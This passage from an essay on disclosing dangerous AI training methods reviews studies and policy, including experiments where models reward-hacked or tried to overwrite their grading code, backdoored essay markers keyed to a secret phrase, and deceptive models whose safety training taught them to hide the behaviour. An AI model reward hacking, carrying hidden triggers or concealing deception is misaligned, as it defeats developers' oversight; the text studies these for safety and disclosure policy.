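Because the experiment was public, others could also question how widely its result applies. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers who fine-tune the whole model have less to worry about. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Because OpenAI keeps the workings of that service secret, the later researchers could not fully check the warning and concentrated on models they could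 examine themselves.

### When a warning becomes training data

A warning about an AI training method might change how later models behave, because developers gather much of their training text from the public internet, where researchers publish such warnings.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. The researchers had a model write two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never did this. Neither included examples of the behaviour. They then trained several models further on one set or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners.

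In the largest model, documents describing Claude as a reward hacker raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents denying it lowered the rate to 3.5%. In a separate model, Haiku, the first kind of document raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One other model showed no increase, and the researchers did not know why.

Many of these offences were mild. In one task, describing a painting in pretentious language counted as reward hacking. Serious cheating was much rarer. After the first set of documents, Haiku tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without them.

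Even the reassuring documents, which described good behaviour, raised from 0.5% to 2.2% the share of answers in which the largest model reasoned about how to earn reward. The researchers think this happened because some of the documents contained the argument that obeying the user is the best way to maximise reward.

Later training similar to what companies use for their products removed most of the harm in Haiku. Attempts to overwrite the grading code fell to zero or close to it, and the increase in deceptive behaviour disappeared. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some of which may have been chance. But the effect could also remain without showing. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to be helpful, which left very little reward-seeking, and then rewarded them for hacking. The models that had earlier learned from the first set of documents became much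 more reward-seeking than the others.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of text was unrealistic. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (words and word fragments). A 2,000-word warning has about 2,700 tokens, so matching that amount would take about 22,000 such warnings. A single technical notice is very unlikely to have this effect, though a frightening story repeated on thousands of websites might come closer.

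### Good examples did more than removing bad ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. For two models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in difficult situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

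| What the model read about AI | Topics covered by the invented documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Internet text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of harm. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference on other topics. The good examples had a much clearer effect, which lasted after all four models received the same further training. When both were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

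The model given extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove later. If so, a developer who deletes every warning from the training data could lose this benefit.

Warnings may not be the main source of the problem, either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text associated with the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The search can't prove that these stories cause the problem, but it suggests that fiction may matter at least as much as research papers.

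### Should researchers keep threat descriptions private?

Hu and colleagues' experiment started a small dispute over what researchers should publish. A post on an effective altruism forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, proposed that people keep a threat private if nobody has discussed it publicly, if recognising it takes special knowledge, or if it would be especially horrific. They could instead tell the few organisations able to act on it. The author thought most other discussion could probably stay public.

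The post also lists reasons not to worry too much. The experiment used more text than a small group of people could write about one threat, and later training removed most of the effect. Documents saying that models behave well might even help. Secrecy would also keep researchers outside the leading companies from knowing which dangers to work on and from correcting mistakes.

Private warnings also don't reach developers who have not started work yet. As a compromise, one commenter on the post suggested making some forum posts visible only to logged-in users, so that programs that collect training text from public pages would not collect them. That would help with accident hazards, but it would not keep a misuse hazard from a malicious person with an account.

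*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions that developers could remove stories about misaligned AI, or technical material on how researchers test models, from training data. A researcher could then publish a warning for people without every new model learning from it. But this relies on each developer choosing to filter, and the developers who most need the warning may be the least careful about their data.

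### Telling developers what to leave out

A warning can recommend a safe recipe instead of describing a dangerous one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. It studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can usually undo that with a few hundred steps of further training.

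The researchers instead filtered the knowledge out of the training text before training. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of terms associated with biological threats. In one version, it removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In another, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing.

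The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

The longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used in their attacks, along with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

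The study shows how to publish protective advice while withholding a risky part. The researchers released their code and models but not the documents they had removed. Other developers lose little because they can run the filter on their own data. A ready-made collection of the removed text would mainly help someone trying to put the knowledge back.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone pastes it into the conversation. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood further training combined with pasted information. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on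 narrow behaviours.

Filtering is therefore no substitute for a warning about emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. A filter for dangerous subjects would let through bad car advice and lists of numbers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data that has passed a filter.

Later work has made filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. According to a summary in *DETER* (2026), this approach works better as models get larger, but less well when it starts late in training. Developers therefore need this advice before the main training run begins.

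### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming. Moonshot did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

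Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
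| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed fewer than 10 of the about 57 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, so the released model was still far better at hacking.

This result probably differs from the biology results because someone can be a good programmer without knowing about dangerous viruses, but finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises this overlap as a reason to doubt how well filtering can limit hacking. Moonshot's result is still useful to other developers because it shows them roughly how much this kind of filtering achieves, without giving them any of the removed material.

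### Did any warning change what developers did?

Emergent misalignment led many researchers to run new experiments, but there is little evidence that it changed how companies train their products. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect and proposed an early-warning system, but they did not say in their paper whether the company adopted it.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it found that a model which learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways, and that standard corrections only partly worked. It then tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, to keep it from connecting the hacking with bad behaviour in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used this technique to train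 its commercial models. Their own tests suggest that it can leave some hidden misalignment, though less when the model learns from its own answers or from examples that include reasoning.

So a published finding about a training hazard changed real training. But Anthropic was responding largely to its own research, as it was when it removed the business training from Opus 4.8. A company that discovers a problem in its own model has seen the evidence and has an obvious reason to act. Neither case shows that a warning persuaded a different company to drop part of its training.

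Moonshot did give something up, but it is hard to say why. *Deep Ignorance* had recommended filtering for open-weight models a year earlier, but O'Brien and colleagues noted at the time that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, so the idea was already spreading. Moonshot was also under other pressure. NIST had published tests by American and British government evaluators in which Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks despite its safeguards. A week before the new release, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Any of these could have influenced the company, as could a wish to avoid blame.

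The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could point to funders who had publicly ruled out paying for the work. AI developers rarely give such clear public evidence of their decisions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents published with new models often omit how much data the developer filtered out. Unless a law requires developers to report such choices, or they tell one another, it will be hard to distinguish a company that changed its training because of a warning from one that ignored it.

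## Could a secrecy order be placed on an AI training method?

The Invention Secrecy Act does not exclude AI. If a company applied for a US patent on a training recipe and a defence agency concluded that disclosing it would harm national security, the patent office would have to issue a secrecy order. But such an order would rarely cover a dangerous recipe, and it would not warn other developers. Other laws apply to more companies, but most of them provide information to governments and not to the people training the next model.

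### Methods that never reach the patent office

AI companies patent some training methods. Google owns a US patent on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Google DeepMind applied to patent a method for teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones, and in 2025 a patent office panel overturned a finding that the method was too abstract to patent.

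For many methods, though, a patent is a poor choice because it discloses the method to every competitor, and its owner can rarely inspect a rival's training run for copying. A company can instead keep the method as a trade secret, which needs no application and never expires. Developers publish other methods as papers or open code, which a secrecy order can't recall.

Trade secret law forbids theft but lets rivals discover the same thing for themselves, so it is no better than a secrecy order at containing a hazard. It also requires no yearly review, and the holder does not have to tell any official that the secret exists.

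A trade secret can even cover the warning. Some American courts have protected "negative know-how", or knowledge of what doesn't work, because it saves competitors the cost of repeating the same failures. If a researcher changed jobs and told the new employer that a certain reward makes models deceitful, the old employer might sue. Federal law protects people who report a suspected crime to the government in confidence, but training a deceitful model is not usually a crime, and the law's protection doesn't cover telling a rival laboratory.

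### Harm to national security

Agencies can ask for a secrecy order when disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says this standard is less demanding than the one for classifying information. As FAS (2018) noted, the agencies have not released their current criteria, so a company can't predict whether a training recipe would qualify.

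A training method fits the standard for a secrecy order best when the danger is that people will misuse the resulting model. For example, a recipe that reliably produced a model able to shut down power grids would resemble the military inventions that agencies already keep secret.

A secrecy order is poorly suited to an accident hazard. Suppose a laboratory finds that a common way of rewarding customer-service models teaches them to lie to their supervisors. An enemy could do little with that fact, and every developer who heard it would be safer. A sensible agency would not issue an order, but the Act gives it no way to pass the warning on.

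A less sensible agency might fear that a warning would save a foreign rival time and trouble, as General Groves may have feared about the stalled reactors at Hanford. The standard for a secrecy order is low enough to allow that argument, and the order would also keep the warning from American developers.

### Developers outside the United States

An American secrecy order has little force in China, where companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek make many of the strongest open-weight models. China has no reciprocal secrecy arrangement with the United States. Even if a Chinese company applied for a US patent, an order could not come about in the usual way, because under USPTO rules defence agencies do not see applications on inventions made abroad.

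China has its own procedure for keeping inventions secret. If laboratories in both countries tried to patent the same dangerous recipe, each government could impose secrecy on its own laboratory without learning that the other had done the same.

### Two proofs in four hours

Secrecy reviews can take months, as George Davida found with his encryption device. The gap between one AI laboratory reaching a result and another reaching the same one can now be much shorter.

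On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about calculations that have no efficient shortcut. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts the releases 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. Anthropic's proof came with 73,000 lines of computer-checkable code and OpenAI's with about 440,000. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs as independent work. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reports that they share some ideas but differ in several key steps. This is what one would expect if neither company had copied the other.

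The discoveries may have been further apart than the releases, since one company could have had its proof for weeks and published only when it saw the other's. Still, by the same day, two laboratories had solved a problem that had been open for 47 years. If the government had barred either one from publishing, the other could still have published.

Some of the same conditions for simultaneous discovery exist for training methods, because the leading laboratories build similar models and read the same papers. But VP ≠ VNP was a famous problem, and nobody has a list of dangerous recipes to search for. The lack of a list should slow down anyone looking for a misuse hazard, but it helps less with an accident hazard, which a developer can run into while building an ordinary product.

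### Export controls

A government can restrict technical knowledge without waiting for a patent application. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The Commerce Department can restrict a technology by adding it to a public list or by writing privately to one company. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the public found out because Nvidia told its investors.

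The department can also act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company said it would have to disable the models for every customer to comply. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restriction on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

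That restriction lasted 18 days and applied to finished models. A similar directive on a training recipe could stop foreign researchers from discussing it with American colleagues, even if the foreign researchers had discovered it. Since US export rules generally exempt published information, officials would have to act before the recipe was published.

### China's published list

China's draft export rules of October 2026 come closer to a public notice. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control catalogue and invited comments until 15 November. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), the catalogue has one list of technologies that may not leave China and a much longer list of those whose export the government restricts.

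China's proposed export bans would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while exports of AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Chan adds in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) that the bans would cover the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data.

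Many of the entries have numerical thresholds. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if any one of these applied:

- Training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Systems that coordinate 60 or more AI agents at once could also qualify, if they met certain standards of speed and consistency.

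Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of the company that owns it to a foreign buyer. The registration names both parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The announcement does not provide for sharing this information with other developers, but the categories of listed technology are public. A ministry spokesperson argued that the precise thresholds show companies where the legal boundary lies.

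The categories give away little, since knowing that China worries about automated malware doesn't teach a reader how to train a model to write it. But most of the thresholds measure size or ability, so a developer can't learn from them which data or rewards have dangerous side effects. A small model fine-tuned on a few thousand harmful examples would fall far below the limits on computing and parameters. A developer also can't tell in advance whether the top-ten rule will apply, because a model's rank is unknown until training ends and changes whenever a competitor releases something better.

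The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 explains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is exempt, despite ranking in the top ten, because DeepSeek has published all its weights. New open-source releases would qualify for nearly automatic licences. These rules make sense for a country that wants its open models to spread, and nobody can recall published weights. But the rules would do little to stop a company from publishing a dangerous recipe.

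AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China and the United States also set up a dialogue and a communications channel in September for incidents involving advanced AI. The channel could carry a warning to China, where American law has no force. It seems best suited to accident hazards, which neither government wants. Each government would then have to decide whether to pass a warning on to its own companies.

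### Who receives incident reports?

Several newer laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table compares them with registration under China's draft and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information voluntarily.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 |
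| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of advanced models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services | Whatever the office puts in its annual reports |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies, without undue delay | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a matter of routine |
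| China's draft export rules | Exporters of listed technology | Planned transfers abroad | The commerce ministry | The public categories, but not the registrations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, voluntarily | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Other members | The information itself, if they belong |

The three incident laws apply after something has gone wrong. Most of the incidents in California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The category closest to a training hazard covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by experimenting on models that had harmed nobody, so a company that made the same discovery would probably not have to report it under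 these laws.

In urgent cases, a Californian developer must alert an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, which should encourage companies to be candid. But a developer about to repeat another company's mistake would have to wait for the yearly summary, and might not recognise the mistake in it.

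European officials could receive more of the detail that developers need. Companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for an analysis of an incident's root cause. If the cause lay in training, that analysis might identify the recipe. The AI Office would then have information useful to other developers, but confidentiality rules would limit how much it could share.

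California also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but lets them cut passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they cut and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, though an honest description of what was cut could itself be a clue to a surprising training hazard.

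### The Frontier Model Forum

Of these systems, only the Forum sends specific information directly to other developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities in advanced AI.

A member that discovered a dangerous recipe could therefore tell several of the companies most likely to stumble on it next without publishing anything. Those companies' engineers could check the result on their own models. Nobody would have to wait for an injury or persuade an official that the subject concerns national security.

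But the Forum can't force a company to help its competitors. Members also have to be careful about competition law. They can tell one another that a method is dangerous, but a joint promise not to use it might look like an agreement to limit competition, especially if the method makes products cheaper or better.

The larger gap is everyone outside the Forum, including Chinese open-weight developers, most university researchers and companies that don't exist yet. Admitting them all would be close to publishing the warning.

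### The free-speech objection

Any American rule that stops researchers from publishing a training method has to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance. The *Progressive* case ended before an appeals court decided whether even a hydrogen bomb design justified one.

The best-known challenge involving computer code is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled that source code is speech because programmers use it to share ideas.

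In 1999 two of three appeal judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. The full appeal court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent. In 2000 another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for the government to regulate what code does.

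The government's best reply is that code is also a tool. Thomas Nelson, the dissenting judge in *Bernstein*, argued that people mostly use encryption code to encrypt things and only occasionally to express ideas. The argument is stronger for AI weights, because nobody reads billions of numbers for their ideas, and people can run them without understanding them. A training script is a harder case, since researchers learn from reading one.

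The government could also design a better licensing system than the one Bernstein fought, with narrow criteria, short deadlines and a quick hearing before a judge. When defending a secrecy order, it can also point out that the inventor chose to apply for a patent.

These replies weaken as the restricted material gets closer to ordinary prose. A paragraph explaining that a certain class of rewards makes models deceitful has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. To suppress that paragraph, officials would probably have to prove that publishing it would cause grave and almost immediate harm. The clearances the NSA is considering for AI-powered cryptography research would face a similar objection, since they would restrict researchers before anyone had found anything.

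American law therefore gives officials the most room to restrict runnable files and the least to restrict general ideas. That suits a warning that names a class of training and leaves out the script, but it helps little when a capable reader can find the recipe from the idea alone.

### If others will soon find it anyway

Suppose five other laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of discovering the same recipe in any month. The chance that none of them finds it is about 74% over three months (0.98<sup>15</sup>) and about 55% over six. If each laboratory's monthly chance is 10%, these figures fall to 21% and 4%.

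A three-month delay can be valuable if people use the time to prepare, but it achieves much less if the finder tells nobody. After the discovery of the encryption flaws, companies and governments could start replacing the weak systems while the method stayed secret. With a misuse hazard, the finder could help others build a test for affected models, and companies that let customers fine-tune their models could learn to block the dangerous data.

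Even if another laboratory rediscovers the recipe, not everyone will have it. The next to find it may be another leading company with good security and a reputation to protect, while a criminal with rented chips may need another year. Secrecy can be worth attempting even if it only limits how many people know the recipe for a while.

But the three-month estimate could easily be wrong, because laboratories do not make discoveries independently. A new generation of models may put the same result within reach of several laboratories at once. In 2025, nobody could have used the 46-year history of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture to predict when the proofs would come.

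Secrecy also hides how many developers have found a recipe. If five laboratories discover the same one and all keep quiet, each may believe nobody else knows it. Meanwhile, a small company that would have avoided the recipe had it known the danger might train a model with it and sell the model to hospitals.

For an accident hazard, that drawback usually rules out secrecy, because there is hardly anyone to delay. For a misuse hazard, a short delay seems worth attempting if people use the time to work on a defence. The finder should end the delay early if they learn that several others have the same result. But they may never learn this unless those others belong to the Frontier Model Forum and choose to speak.

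## What could a usable warning contain, and why would anyone believe it?

Someone who finds a dangerous training recipe and warns others has to choose how much to say. They may also have to persuade developers to give up a useful method without showing them all the evidence.

### Five versions of one warning

Take the invented recipe again, with its 100,000 combinations at $500 each and only one that is dangerous. Suppose it is a recipe for essay markers, and the dangerous combination produces the kind that gives top marks for a secret phrase. The five choices, with ten options each, are the source of the sample essays, the reward, the order of the stages, the length of training and the starting model. The finder could build up a warning like this:

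1. "One way of training essay markers produces a dangerous model."
2. "The danger arises with sample essays from source C. Affected models give top marks to a few very poor essays."
3. "Run this program on your finished model. It reports pass or fail."
4. "If you need source C, use reward 2 or reward 7. Neither produces the fault."
5. For vetted readers only: "Here are all five choices, with our data and results."

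| What the warning includes so far | Combinations left for a copier | Cost of trying them all | What a careful developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard exists | 100,000 | $50 million | Test more widely, or ask the finder for details |
| Its class and symptoms | 10,000 | $5 million | Avoid source C and use the other 90,000 combinations |
| A pass-or-fail test | 10,000 | $5 million | Check any finished model, however it was trained |
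| A safe alternative | 8,000 | $4 million | Keep using source C with either safe reward |
| Full details for vetted readers | 1 for a vetted reader, 8,000 for everyone else | $500 or $4 million | If vetted, repeat the result and avoid only the one combination |

A bare statement that a dangerous training recipe exists doesn't tell a developer what to avoid, and it tells someone who wants to copy the recipe only that there is one to find.

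Naming source C helps both of them much more. The sample warning describes the symptom a teacher would notice, a poor essay with a top mark. It leaves out the secret phrase, because mentioning it would tell a cheat that someone can trigger the fault at will.

The test reveals nothing more about the recipe as long as it reports only pass or fail. If it gave a score that rose with each correct choice, the copier could work out the four remaining choices one at a time, in at most 40 trials costing $20,000.

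The safe alternative is for developers who can't do without source C. It gives them back 2,000 combinations but shortens the copier's search by a fifth, which seems a good trade. But readers can infer more from a recommendation than it states. If most developers use reward 4 and the warning recommends changing only that, readers will suspect reward 4, which would leave 1,000 combinations to search. Readers of the NSA's encryption advice made a similar inference from its list of stopgaps. The finder can make the inference harder by also recommending a few harmless changes.

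With full details, vetted readers can check the finding and improve the test, but one leak would cut the copier's cost to $500. For an accident hazard, the finder can skip all these stages and publish everything.

### Testing the finished model

A test can serve as a warning without naming the recipe because it measures only how the finished model behaves. An essay-marking model that responds to a secret phrase has the same fault whatever data and rewards produced it. The test may therefore catch models trained with dangerous recipes that nobody has reported, and schools can use it on models they buy.

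For example, the program could have a model mark 1,000 poor essays, each with a different phrase added, and fail the model if any essay gets a top mark. A model whose secret phrase isn't among the 1,000 would pass. Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a hidden fault of this kind. It behaved well on ordinary questions but badly when a user mentioned a fishing trip.

A saboteur could also keep adjusting a model until it passed a public test. The finder can make that harder by keeping the test items private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that bypass AI safeguards, publishing the results but keeping the prompts and other evidence for vetted auditors.

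A test of the finished model sometimes comes too late. A developer can easily throw away a $500 model, but a company that has spent months and millions of dollars on one will want to repair it, and the repair may fail. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to deceive whenever a certain trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one kind taught the models to hide it better. A test is also too late if the developer has already published the model's weights or let the model do harm inside the company.

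Developers can reduce these risks by testing copies saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that a copy saved before the misalignment appears may be nearly as useful as the finished model.

Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. The level would depend on what the research could enable, whatever the researchers intended. At the two highest levels, researchers would have to develop ways to detect and reduce the deception alongside the deception. A researcher who discovered a dangerous recipe and followed this rule would have a test ready before announcing the hazard.

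### Hash commitments

If a warning leaves out the recipe, readers have to trust its author. They have some reason not to, since a company could invent a hazard to steer competitors away from a profitable method, or could be wrong.

One partial remedy is a hash commitment. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to make two files with the same fingerprint. The finder can use one as follows:

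1. Write the recipe and the results in a file.
2. Add a long random number to the file.
3. Calculate the file's hash and publish it with the warning.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, publish the file so that anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

If the hashes match, the finder had that exact file when the warning came out.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a copier could hash all 100,000 combinations of the five choices on an ordinary computer and look for a match. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary hashes of short inputs are easy to crack this way.

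A commitment can prove that a claim existed by a certain date but not that it is true, because a hoaxer can hash an invented recipe just as easily. Someone could even publish hashes of ten contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. But a commitment lets researchers claim credit later by proving they were first, which gives them less reason to rush to publish.

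### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing the secret. In March 2026, researchers at Google and several partners used one to support a warning about quantum computers.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could within minutes break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects bitcoin. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. The team withheld the circuit, the sequence of quantum operations that lets the attack run on so few qubits. But they worried that an estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum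 vulnerabilities responsibly* that the team consulted the US government and chose a proof that others could verify "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

The team wrote a program that runs a circuit on test inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and operations. They ran it on their secret circuit, using software that produces a mathematical proof that the program ran as written. Then they published the program, the proof and a hash of the circuit.

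The program derived its 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not simply pick easy ones. If the circuit gave wrong answers to more than 1% of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99<sup>9024</sup>, or about 1 in 2<sup>130</sup>. Rarer errors don't matter much, because the attack still works if a few answers are wrong.

The proof covered only one step, which the full attack repeats 28 times. Readers could work out the total number of operations from a published formula, but the figures for physical qubits and minutes depended on assumptions about future hardware. The proof also revealed a few features of the design, which the team considered harmless because other recent designs shared them.

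### How the proof failed to protect the secret

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof that passed Google's check. The forged proof appeared to show a circuit that used no resource-intensive operations, while Google's circuits needed more than two million. The company found two bugs in the checking program. One let the company disguise those operations so that the program ran them without counting them. The other let a circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't.

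Google fixed the bugs, and its own estimates were unaffected. But nobody could have told the forged proof from a genuine one by examining it. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs do not remove the need for trust. Readers have to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions.

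The secret lasted about two months. Schrottenloher (2026) published a complete design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Gidney (2026), who had found Google's improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. He explained that the team had described a key technique in an earlier paper about a different algorithm, and that Schrottenloher had made the connection.

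Gidney now thinks "We should just publish openly". Announcing a secret solution draws more people to the problem, which is easier to solve once they know a solution exists. Criminals can also use a proof to identify whom to threaten.

A more convincing warning about a training recipe would also give copiers more reason to search for it. Suppose a copier has 10,000 combinations left to try, testing them all would cost $5 million, and the right one would bring in $20 million. If the copier thinks the warning has a 10% chance of being true, the expected gain is $2 million and the search will probably cost the full $5 million, so it isn't worthwhile. If a proof removes the doubt, the copier can expect to spend about $2.5 million to gain $20 million.

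Training would also be much harder to prove than a circuit, because the software has to prove every step of a computation. Google's computation took billions of steps. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning a fairly small, billion-parameter language model on a million tokens takes about 6 million billion operations, roughly a million times more. Proving a large training run therefore looks impractical at present.

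The finder could instead prove that a secret model fails a public test, which would take less computing because running a model takes far less than training one. But this would show only that a bad model exists, not that an innocent-looking recipe produced it, because its owner might have directly trained it to misbehave.

### Replication by outsiders

The most useful evidence for a training hazard is an independent repeat of the experiment, which seems to be rare in AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study in which none of the ten papers examined cited an independent check of its central claim, though the sample was small and only one person assessed it.

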